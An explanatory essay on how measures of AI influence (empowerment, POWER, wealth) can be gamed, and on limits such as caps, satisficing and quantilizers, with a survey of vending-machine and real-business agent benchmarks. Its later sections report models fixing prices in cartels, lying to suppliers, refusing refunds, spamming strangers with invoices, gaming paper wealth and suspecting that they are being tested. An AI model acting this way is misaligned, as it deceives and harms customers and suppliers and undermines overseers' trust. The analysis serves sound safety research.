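These cases resemble a problem studied in agents with ordinary goals. Amodei and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none. The AI researcher Tom Everitt and colleagues use the term reward tampering for interference with the process that determines an agent's reward. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and turning the camera towards a log looks like the second kind.

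The cleaning robot benefits from a sensor that always gives the same favourable reading, but an agent that maximizes empowerment would score 0 bits with such a sensor, because it needs readings that vary with what it does. It would therefore connect its outputs to its inputs as directly as it could, rather than blind itself.

The log is also accurate. A robot that disables its vision ends up with a false picture of the office, which its designers could in principle discover by inspecting the office. In the lamp example nobody has falsified anything, because the agent's actions do determine what the camera records, and the formula gives the correct value of the quantity it defines. Tamper-proof sensors would stop the delivery robot from deceiving its receiver, but they would not solve the problem in the case of the onlooker with a notebook.

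An agent could also tamper with an empowerment score in the ordinary way, for instance by overwriting the file that stores the estimate. Defences against reward tampering would apply in that case, but not when the estimate is correct and the definition of empowerment is at fault.

### Measuring effects on the world instead

The usual fix is to measure how much information the agent's actions carry into the future state of the world, whether or not the agent observes that state. Cannell considers this the most obvious solution and a better formalization of power.

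It does deal with the mirror, because the agent scores the same with the mirror as without it. When the agent raises an arm, the state already includes the arm's position, and that position determines the reflection.

The onlooker problem is harder to fix. Amodei and colleagues define empowerment by the agent's future state rather than its observations, but the onlooker still gives the agent the maximum score because the notebook is part of the world. Text that an echo command leaves on a screen is also part of the world.

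Taken literally, the repair gives almost every situation the same score. Every action leaves some trace, such as a footprint or a slightly warmer key. If an agent has eight actions that leave eight different traces, it scores 3 bits whether it is in a locked cell or at the controls of a ship. Noise erases some traces, which makes the problem less extreme in practice, but a detailed description of the world will always contain many differences that nobody cares about.

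Designers therefore have to decide which differences count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the full state as the special case in which its selection matrix keeps everything. Leaving something out requires judging how important it is. Excluding written records would solve the problem of the onlooker's notebook, but it would also exclude the main thing worth controlling for a novelist.

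Csaky proposes giving an agent credit for controlling a factor only if changing that factor would help the agent learn something it needs to know or would affect how well a task goes. In worlds built to separate the methods, an agent maximizing plain empowerment chooses a factor that it can set freely but that doesn't affect the task, no matter how much this leaves unknown. An agent using the filtered measure avoids that factor whenever a better option is within reach. But somebody has to specify the task and the facts worth learning, so anyone who wants an agent to gather influence first and choose goals later would have to make part of that choice in advance.

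### Controls that nobody understands

A measure of influence can fail even when it covers the right part of the world. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, replying to Cannell, described an AI that wanted to maximize the information a person's actions carry into the state of the world. The AI could force the person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions, and let the encrypted stream determine the fate of the universe. The person would have full control according to the measure, but no idea how to bring about a future they wanted.

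Encryption never maps two different messages to the same result, so it does not lower the score. If the box has 8 buttons and there are 8 possible futures, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign a different future to each button. Every assignment gives the person 3 bits, but only one matches the labels on the buttons, and an AI that maximizes the score has no reason to prefer it to the other 40,319.

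Replacing empowerment with effective empowerment does not help. If the person presses buttons roughly at random because they cannot tell what any of them does, their actions still carry 3 bits of information about which future occurs. A person who always pressed the same button would have 0 bits, so the AI would have an incentive to keep the person pressing buttons at random.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, describes a closely similar case in which an AI hands somebody a remote control for the universe without telling them what the buttons do. This doesn't particularly empower them. The remote control might still become useful if its effects were reversible, because its owner could try each button and remember the result. The encryption box is worse. With a good cipher, a button's effect can depend on everything the person pressed before, so experience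 doesn't help, and nobody can undo a choice about the fate of the universe.

Less extreme versions are more likely in practice. A commenter on the same post compared composing at a piano with writing a program that sets the sound wave directly. The program can produce any sound, including every sound the piano makes, yet most musicians can do more with the piano. An assistant that maximized the measure hard would replace the piano with the program.

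The Alignment Forum commenter had a second objection, which applies even when the person understands the controls perfectly. People may want to limit their own power because they want others to have some, know that power would corrupt their values, or don't want a typing error to be able to destroy the sun. Locking the worst of eight buttons reduces the person's empowerment from 3 bits to log₂ 7, about 2.81 bits. A helpful AI would add the lock, but one that maximizes the person's empowerment would refuse because of the 0.19 bits lost.

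### Counting the same options more finely

These scores also depend on how someone lists the actions and their results. Suppose the log of presses on the 8 buttons starts to record how hard the agent pressed, on a four-point scale. The 8 actions become 32, and empowerment rises from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to log₂ 32 = 5 bits, although the agent has no more influence over the lamp than before.

Recounting options raises empowerment only if the lists of actions and results both become more detailed. If the agent can vary the pressure but the log records only the number of the button, the score stays at 3 bits, because the four variants of a press lead to the same result. Adding synonyms for actions is therefore harmless on its own. Other measures lack this protection. Suppose a designer estimates effective empowerment by having a person choose at random from a list of actions. If the list has one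 way of turning a switch on and one way of turning it off, the score is 1 bit. If it has three ways of turning the switch on (with the left hand, the right hand and an elbow) and one way of turning it off, the score falls to 0.81 bits.

POWER can also rise when someone carelessly records each of four rooms under two names. If every name gets its own random reward, the duplicates raise POWER from 4/5 to 8/9.

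The score also depends on the size of a single action. Suppose an agent types on a screen and the measure covers its next five actions. If each action is one keystroke on a 26-letter keyboard, the agent scores 5 × log₂ 26, or about 23.5 bits. If each action is one word from a vocabulary of 10,000, it scores 5 × log₂ 10,000, or about 66.4 bits. Comparing an agent that outputs letters with one that outputs words is therefore meaningless unless both are measured on a common basis, for example over the same number of seconds.

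An influence score can also depend on how the world is described. Amodei and colleagues observe a similar problem with measures of change in the environment, which can depend on whether the representation treats a spinning fan as constant or as constantly changing. If the description records only whether the fan is on or off, an agent that can switch it has 1 bit of influence over it. If the description also distinguishes 16 positions of the blades, and the agent can time its action so that they stop at any of these, it has 4 bits from the stopped positions alone.

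Continuous quantities have no finest description. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to the sensor because the capacity could otherwise be infinite. For one quantity, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the strength of the agent's effect and N is the strength of the noise. If P/N is 15, the agent has 2 bits. A sensor with a seventeenth of the noise raises the ratio to 255 and the score to 4 bits, although the agent moves as before. A better sensor can be useful, but it shouldn't count as doubling the agent's influence.

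Listing goals more finely can also lower a score. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, the list of possible goals always includes one that the present situation already satisfies. Suppose a person can also attain any of 8 others for certain. Ignoring delay, the sum inside the measure's logarithm is 9, and the person has about 3.17 bits of power. Now suppose each of the 8 goals is split into four variants. If the person can choose the variant, the sum is 33 and the score rises to 5.04 bits. If chance decides the variant, the person's situation is the same as before the split, but they can attain each of the 32 variants only with probability 1/4. With the suggested exponent of 2, each variant contributes 1/16, so the sum is 1 + 32/16 = 3 and the score falls to 1.58 bits.

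Recounting options becomes dangerous when the agent that maximizes the score also writes the descriptions. An assistant that keeps the list of its user's options can raise its score by dividing "travel to Paris" into one entry for each seat on the train. Similarly, an owner can increase measured wealth by raising the book value of assets without acquiring any. A list that the agent cannot edit would prevent such recounting, but whoever wrote it would still have decided which kinds of options count for more.

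### Passwords that an agent could type but cannot find

Some options are distinct and valuable but not practically available. Cannell's example is cryptocurrency. Any of us could today type a fairly short sequence of characters that would give us control of billions of dollars. Because empowerment takes a maximum over all possible actions, it treats that money much as if it were already in our bank accounts.

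A typical private key has 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Typing it takes under a minute, but there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years to try them all. A measure that includes the right key among an agent's options counts something the agent will never be able to do on purpose. The lottery ticket that led Turner and colleagues to revise POWER is a milder case, because a person can buy a ticket and hope to win.

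Salge and colleagues note that an empowerment-driven agent does not choose its actions from the distribution that achieves the maximum. The formula leaves out how the agent would find the action it needs.

Cannell also describes how the formula treats the agent as a black box outside the world that can always send any sequence of signals. A real agent is part of the world, and somebody can unplug or dismantle it. A measure that kept counting the signals the agent could have sent would show no loss when this happened. Cannell concludes that an agent needs a realistic model of itself, including its limited ability to compute, and should consider only the states it is likely to be able to reach.

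*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines a restricted version called feasible empowerment, which counts only sequences of actions that fit within the agent's starting budget. This removes plans that need more fuel or money than the agent has. It removes the password only if the budget also accounts for finding the right sequence, because sixty-four keystrokes take little physical effort, and typing the right key takes no more than typing a wrong one.

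Cannell does not think these problems matter much for safety, since any powerful AI will have to overcome them. This is plausible for an AI that uses influence to reach other goals, because it will fail if it counts on passwords it cannot find or spends its time in front of a mirror. An AI whose final objective is the score gets no such correction. The argument is weaker still when the AI scores a person's influence, because an AI that understands its own limits very well can still apply a formula that assumes its user has no limits.

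### Counting only what a person can foresee

Heitzig and Potham's measure comes closest to handling the encryption box because its model of how people actually behave can include what a person knows about the controls.

The 8 buttons can be scored with one goal for each future and one goal that the present already satisfies. A person who knows what every button does can attain any of the 8 futures for certain and scores 3.17 bits, as before. A person facing the encryption box can only guess, so they attain whichever future they aim for with probability 1/8. The squared probabilities sum to 1 + 8 × (1/8)² = 1.125, which gives a score of about 0.17 bits. With 1,024 unexplained buttons, the score would be about 0.001 bits, while empowerment would rise from 3 bits to 10. An AI that maximizes this measure has a reason to label the buttons, and Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to encourage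 good communication.

The improvement comes entirely from the model of human behaviour. The measure is provably never lower than empowerment if the possible outcomes are the only goals, the exponent is 1 and the person is fully rational. It can fall below empowerment only when the model includes the person's limitations. The AI therefore needs a model of how the world works, a list of possible goals and a prediction of what the person would do to pursue each one, but it doesn't need to know which goal the person has.

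Errors in that prediction make the score wrong. If the AI wrongly believes the person would press the right button nine times in ten, it will credit the encryption box with log₂(1 + 8 × 0.81), about 2.90 bits, which is nearly as much as a set of labelled controls. Some such errors are likely. A model of average behaviour will overestimate what a beginner can do in a cockpit and underestimate what a pilot can do. The model also has to predict how people will react to technology that doesn't exist yet.

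One online critic of empowerment thinks the central difficulty is recognizing when a choice leaves someone worse off. To do this, an AI needs a model of human irrationality, because an ideal reasoner would never make such a mistake. The critic regards modelling irrationality as an ill-posed problem that contains most of the difficulty of aligning AI. This objection may be too strong for simple controls, since it is fairly easy to find out whether a person knows what a button does. Predicting how they would use great wealth over several decades is much harder, and a plan to gather influence for later use depends on predictions like that.

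For the simpler cases, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests tests that do not require a full model. One is whether people can predict the important features of what a system will do. Another is whether they merely rubber-stamp an AI's decisions, which a tester can check by sending them decisions they ought to reject. Before taking credit for a new control, an assistant could apply the first test by asking its user what each button will do and counting only the correct answers. Teaching the user the answers would also raise the score, but the user would then have learned to work the controls.

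The encryption box would fail this test, but the echo command would pass because anyone can predict that pressing a key will make its letter appear on the screen.

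## What maximizing wealth does

A bank balance seems to avoid these problems. An agent cannot raise its balance by pointing a camera at a log of its own actions or by listing every seat on a train, and the balance does not include money behind a password that nobody can guess.

Money also looks more neutral between goals than other resources do. A stack of timber is nearly useless to someone who wants to see Japan rather than build a house, but $10,000 can pay for timber, a flight or violin lessons. An AI that does not yet know what its user will want therefore seems to favor no particular goal by collecting money.

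But how useful money is depends on what is for sale and at what price. If timber becomes more expensive and flights become cheaper, the same $10,000 buys less for builders and more for travellers. It also depends on how much other people can pay. A family with $600,000 can outbid neighbours with $500,000 for the only house on a lake. If the neighbours' savings double before the sale, they can outbid the family, although the family's own balance hasn't changed. And some people want things that nobody sells, such as a friend's forgiveness or the survival of a language with few speakers. Money helps them only indirectly, so an AI that maximizes wealth serves them less well than it serves someone who wants a boat.

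An agent with little money has to take prices as they are. Under hard maximization, it may become rich enough to change them, and some ways of doing so raise its measured wealth without giving it more goods.

### Wealth on paper

People usually value a holding by multiplying its quantity by the price of the latest trade. This works for small holdings, because the owner could sell at about that price. But suppose an AI issues a million tokens and sells 100 of them at $10 each. It has received $1,000, and at the latest price its remaining tokens are worth almost $10 million. If the price falls by $1 for every further 1,000 tokens sold, it reaches zero after 10,000 tokens, and by then the AI has taken in about $50,000. Its wealth at the latest price was about 200 times what it could have spent.

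Something similar happened at Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who also ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets included about $5.8 billion in FTT, a token that FTX had issued. Other holders rushed to sell, the price collapsed within days, and both companies filed for bankruptcy that month.

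An agent can also set the price without finding a buyer. If the AI's second account buys one token from its first for $20, the AI has the same amount of money as before, but the latest price has doubled and its tokens are now worth almost $20 million on paper. Language models have already produced small cases of paper income. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models tried to make real money for 72 hours. Grok 4.5 paid itself $5, which Bottleneck Labs left out of Grok's revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Nobody paid, but a ledger that counts invoices as income when they go out would have recorded the full amount. Qwen sent the invoices because an email service had blocked its messages and it had noticed that a payment company would deliver invoices, not because it was trying to inflate its books.

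Making a good scarce is more harmful, because it can actually increase the agent's wealth. Suppose a town has 100 sacks of grain at $10 each and a trader owns 60 of them. People need grain and will pay a lot more before they buy less, so when the trader burns 20 sacks, the price doubles. The trader's remaining 40 sacks are then worth $800, up from $600 for the original 60.

| | Before the fire | After the fire |
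|---|---|---|
| Sacks in the town | 100 | 80 |
| Price per sack | $10 | $20 |
| Value of the trader's grain | $600 | $800 |
| Value of all the grain | $1,000 | $1,600 |

The trader can now sell the remaining 40 sacks and buy more of everything except grain, but the people who need the grain are worse off. An AI that maximized the town's total measured wealth would also burn grain, because that total rises too. Including everyone's wealth in the objective therefore doesn't prevent this harm when wealth is measured at current prices.

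Counting only cash, or what a holding would fetch if the owner had to sell it this month, removes most of the paper wealth in the first two cases, but the fire still doesn't count as a loss. Valuing all goods at last year's prices would fix that, but somebody then has to decide which goods to include and how much weight to give each one. For example, an index that gives grain a large weight favours people who spend most of their money on food.

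### Expected wealth and likely wealth

Even an agent that holds only cash needs to know what to maximize when an investment's outcome is uncertain. Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can make double-or-nothing bets and wins each with probability 0.6. Each dollar bet returns 0.6 × $2 = $1.20 on average, so a gambler who maximizes expected wealth bets everything in every round. After 20 rounds, the gambler's expected wealth is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times the starting amount.

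The agent has a 0.6²⁰ chance, about 0.004%, of winning all 20 bets and ending up with more than a billion dollars. Otherwise it has nothing. If 100,000 people each made these bets separately, their total wealth would grow 38-fold on average, and about four of them would own all of it. If a single AI made the same bets on behalf of everyone, they would almost certainly all lose everything.

The usual alternative is a rule that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Instead of expected wealth, it maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, which is the same as maximizing the long-run rate of growth. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of their money each time and wins with probability p, this rate is

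g(f) = p log₂(1 + f) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − f).

It is highest at f = 2p − 1, which is 20% for these bets. The table shows the results of 20 rounds at different stakes, as multiples of the starting sum.

| Stake per round | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.49 | 1.35 | 76% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.19 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 40% | 4.66 | 0.95 | 42% |
| 100% | 38.3 | 0 | 0.004% |

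As a gambler bets a larger fraction of their wealth each time, expected wealth keeps rising, but median wealth rises only up to the Kelly fraction and then falls. At twice the Kelly fraction, a typical gambler loses a little money even though the bets are strongly in their favour.

Kelly derived the rule from information theory, and it is closely related to empowerment. At the best stake, the gambler's money grows by 0.029 doublings per round, which is exactly the capacity, in bits, of a two-way switch that ends up in the wrong position 40% of the time. If the number of things a person can buy is proportional to their wealth, each doubling adds one bit of empowerment.

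Choosing the Kelly rule is still a judgement about what people should want. The rule treats going from $1,000 to $2,000 as exactly as good as going from $1 million to $2 million, and treats losing everything as infinitely bad. Not everybody values money this way. Someone who has $1,000 and needs $30,000 for an operation would have an 8% chance of reaching $32,000 by staking everything five times in a row. If they bet the Kelly fraction instead, their chance of reaching $30,000 within 20 rounds would be less than one in 10,000. Someone who lives on their savings might reasonably bet less than the Kelly fraction, or nothing at all.

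The rule also assumes that the gambler knows the odds. If the true chance of winning is 55% but the gambler believes it is 60%, they stake 20% of their wealth, which is twice the right amount, and the median gain disappears. An AI that picks the most promising of a thousand investments is likely to make this error, because the highest estimate is usually too high. Kelly betting also assumes that the investor can keep making similar bets, reinvests everything, and is too small to affect the odds. A fund that owns half of a country's farmland is too large to meet the last condition. The rule doesn't guarantee a profit over a short period either, and the Kelly gambler in the table loses money 40% of the time.

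### From text adventures to simulated businesses

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, an early test of how maximizing a score affects an agent's conduct. It consists of 134 text adventure games in which an agent chooses among listed actions. Labels on the scenes record harm to others, deception and gains in power. An agent trained to maximize game points behaved less morally, and was less averse to power, than one that chose at random. Prompting language models to behave ethically reduced the harm they did. However, the points were not money, and the writers of the games had already decided which misdeeds would earn points.

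More recent simulations leave the agent to invent its own methods. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model searches for suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and deals with customers who demand refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it and others go out of business. Under its instructions, the primary goal is to maximize profits and the bank balance, and the model will be judged "solely" on that balance. Unrealized profits do not count, so the model cannot raise its score by overvaluing its stock.

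*CoffeeBench* (2026) uses a measure closer to book wealth. Six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two shops for 90 simulated days. Each maximizes its own net income, under accounting rules that revalue each firm's holdings at the end of every period. The most successful roasters sold a lot at higher prices, and the best one paid far less than the others for its inputs. Part of their income therefore came from getting better terms from the farms and shops.

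Scores on Vending-Bench 2 have risen quickly. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average of $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It remembered the paper that describes the test, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and because it bargained weakly, it paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks its reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score.

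The leaderboard can average runs by the arithmetic mean, which corresponds to expected wealth, or by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and corresponds to the Kelly rule. Suppose one model ends its two runs with $100 and $20,000, and another ends both with $8,000. The first model has the higher arithmetic mean, at $10,050, but its geometric mean is only $1,414, so the second model ranks higher by that measure.

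### Cartels, false quotes and refused refunds

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score. Competition reduces what they earn. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 against two rivals.

Models soon began agreeing not to compete, since they could earn more that way. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals who had run short. Like the grain trader's fire, a cartel makes buyers pay more without adding to the goods they can buy.

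Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in five arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In additional simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. The difference is partly because Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many emails, but even after allowing for that, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often. In one run Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and then considered proposing it as "market stabilization". In another case it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices.

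Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while its GPT rival broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing up the products. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six arena games. Days earlier, Anthropic had presented Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to TechFeed. Good results on general tests of honesty may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when its balance is at stake.

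Deceiving suppliers was more common than collusion. In one run described in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told another supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had asked for but did not get, and the new supplier matched the false price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old distributor's price list. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This excludes cases where a model misremembers a price, which happens often.

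### What came from the instruction and what came from the model

The instruction made this behaviour profitable, because refunds lower the bank balance, discounts obtained by lying raise it, and the score doesn't include the effects on customers or suppliers. But models responded very differently to this incentive. The table shows their average balances after a year alone and the conduct that Andon Labs reported in September 2026.

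| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

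The honest model earned the most, so misconduct was not necessary for a high score, and it did not reliably help. Fable 5 initiated every cartel in its five arena runs and still finished behind both rivals. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won in April without lying to suppliers or denying refunds, both of which Opus 4.7 did. The article relies on a post by Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes GPT-5.5. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Such comparisons cannot establish whether honesty reduces earnings, because the models also differ in skill. A cleaner test would run one model through the same year twice, adding an instruction to be honest in only one of the runs.

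Experiments on pricing come closer to this because they vary the instruction. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents set prices over 300 periods. Agents told to maximize profits, with no mention of collusion, set prices above the competitive level, at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. Explicit encouragement to collude made collusion 38% more profitable. But agents told to minimize profit still kept it above zero, and agents told to maximize demand sold less than those told to minimize profit, apparently because they were reluctant to give up their margin. The models therefore had some preference for profit that did not come from their instructions.

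The survey *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes earlier experiments with firms run by GPT-4. Their prices drifted above the competitive level even when the firms exchanged no messages, and came close to the price a cartel would set once they could talk. Removing the email system would thus weaken collusion but not prevent it.

Restraint may also weaken as designers optimize harder for money. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) started with agents that already charged more than the competitive price, and repeatedly rewrote their prompts to increase profit. The agents' prices became more stable, each agent's profit moved closer to the monopoly level, and the behaviour carried over to new markets. Their total profit did not change significantly, so the optimization mainly improved their coordination, even though nobody had asked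 them to collude.

It is harder to know how much of this conduct would continue outside a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation, and Fable 5.2 spent its year looking for signs of a test. A model may lie more than it otherwise would if it believes nobody is real, or less if it suspects it is being tested.

### Agents with real money

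Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop in its office as a preliminary test of whether AI can "manage and acquire economic resources". In a later trial with the *Wall Street Journal*, Claude failed through incompetence rather than greed. Futurism recounts that it started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

The seven models that Bottleneck Labs tested in 2026 were more capable and did more harm. Each had $300, a computer, a bank account and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Together they sent 2,797 emails, but as in the vending simulations, the same instruction led to very different conduct. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum and advertised a résumé service to them so persistently that one started a public thread to complain. Qwen briefly considered whether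 an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then decided that it was a legitimate sales action. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. Most of the others were idle most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours without a break.

The seven agents earned nothing except $5 that Grok paid itself. Their bank balances fell by about $360 in total. Running the models cost about $2,800 more, but that money did not come out of their accounts. An agent that maximizes its own balance has no reason to save on costs that somebody else pays.

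In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on 15 real businesses run by three newer models. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and had to run them without human help. Andon Labs prohibited unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds, which ruled out much of what had gone wrong in the earlier experiment.

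| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten them all. The model that came first sold nothing and won because it spent the least. Seventy-seven hours is a short time to find customers, and some of the businesses might have become profitable later, but a score based on the final balance doesn't count what an agent has built or learned.

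## Limits on the score and on the search

The failures described so far tend to get worse the harder an agent tries to maximize its score. A designer without a better measure could therefore keep the current one and limit how hard the agent maximizes it. They could limit the score, for example by giving no credit for a bank balance above $1 million, or limit the search, so that the agent doesn't always take the highest-scoring option it finds. They could also penalize the agent for any influence it gains for itself.

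### Caps and satisficing

A cap on measured influence, m, can work well in the earlier ten-unit example. Without a cap, hard maximization of m leaves nothing for the unmeasured good, v, and the true value is 3.16. If m above 6 adds nothing to the score and the AI uses the idle units first, it stops at m = 6 and v = 4, where the true value is 4.45, almost the best possible. But a cap of 10 would change nothing, and choosing the right cap requires knowing something about v.

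The cap also limits how far v has to fall, but the AI can still lower v further than necessary. An AI that starts at (1, 4) could reach m = 6 by taking all four units from v and one idle unit. Its score would be the same as for any other way of reaching m = 6, but the true value would be 2.45, down from 3.00 at the start.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent with a capped goal may still gather resources without limit. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of a chapter of his book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it always values becoming more certain that there are ten over stopping.

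The same argument applies to influence. Suppose an AI scores 1 if its user has at least $1 million and 0 otherwise, and that it is 99% sure the money is there. If each audit of the accounts halves the remaining doubt, the first audit adds 0.005 to the expected score, the second adds 0.0025, and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If audits don't lower its score, the AI will keep auditing, and it may buy computers to run the audits and hire guards to protect the bank.

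A satisficer avoids this trap by accepting any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. In the example from *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, an agent with a target of 9 paperclips meets its target once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, so it has no reason to count them again. But it also has no reason to prefer a modest plan to an extreme one, since both pass. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer, because maximizing can be an extremely effective way to reach a threshold.

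In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli extended the earlier theorems about power to agents that do not maximize. They found that the results hold as long as the agent is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal redirects it towards different outcomes. Suppose an agent can reach outcome A immediately, but can reach B, C and D only after gaining power. A goal gives the four outcomes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. A maximizer picks the outcome worth 4, and a satisficer picks at random between the two worth at least 3. Averaged over all 24 possible goals, the satisficer gains power three quarters of the time, as often as the maximizer does.

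This happens because the agent chooses among outcomes. A traveller who picks a random city on a map will probably need a passport, while one who takes random steps will rarely leave the neighbourhood. The result also counts all possible goals equally, and designers won't choose goals that way. It matters most for an AI with a capped goal other than influence. If the goal is influence itself, the AI seeks power by design, and the threshold determines how much power it has to get.

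An added limit on effort answers Bostrom's argument more directly. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes a test for whether a goal is limited enough. A goal fails if there is a sequence of plans that take more and more effort and that the agent would rate as better and better. The audits are such a sequence. If the AI loses 0.0001 points for each audit, it stops after six, because the seventh would add less than 0.0001 to the expected score.

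Arbital adds that the limit has to cover every part of the system, because an AI with a modest goal could still contain a process that tries to maximize memory efficiency. Effort also has to be measured, and minimizing that measure would be another hard optimization. For example, the easiest way to put $1 million in a user's account might be to steal it. A fixed budget for effort is safer than a reward for using as little as possible, although a theft that took little effort would also fit within the budget.

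Capping the score does little to stop an agent from protecting options that nobody uses. The pilot who can reach 16 positions has 4 bits of empowerment, so a copilot whose score is capped at 3 bits can give up eight of those positions without losing anything. But landing on the last of the fuel reduces the score to zero, which is below the cap, so the copilot still loses score by landing.

### Quantilizers

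Jessica Taylor, who proved the theorem behind Christiano's 99-to-1 example, proposed limiting the search instead, using an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution that gives each possible action a probability, which might be how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base's probability. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by their base probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the base, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

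This gives a guarantee about harms that nobody thought to measure. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base, and let Q(a) be its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding the rest of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that an action does, and is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a).

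With q = 1%, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the base's. If a person choosing normally would cause $10 of damage on average, the quantilizer causes at most $1,000 on average. If the base includes a catastrophic action with probability one in a billion, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most one in ten million, even if that action has the highest score. Taylor also proves that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

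The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If the catastrophic action has a probability of 1% under the base, a quantilizer with q = 1% may take it every time. The base also has to contain good actions often enough for the top 1% to be useful. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer will avoid handing its work to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base. That was a reasonable hope in 2015, but people now routinely delegate tasks to powerful AI agents, and a base that copies human behaviour would include such delegation.

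A long series of decisions weakens the guarantee much more. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of buying any plot of land they are offered, and owning more land always means more influence. A quantilizer with q = 1% then buys every plot, and each purchase stays within the limit of 100 times the base probability. But the person would buy 20 plots in a row with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, while the quantilizer is certain to do so. If the harm comes from one owner holding all 20 plots, the guarantee for single decisions gives no useful protection.

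The designer could restore the guarantee for the whole series by applying the quantilizer once, to all 20 decisions together. A person buys at least two of the plots in about 1.7% of such series and at least three in only 0.1%, so a plan from the top 1% usually contains two purchases, and the quantilizer gains only a little more influence than a person would. Quantilizing the decisions one at a time is safe enough if the harm of each decision is separate and adds up, but it is hard to know in advance that no harm depends on the combination.

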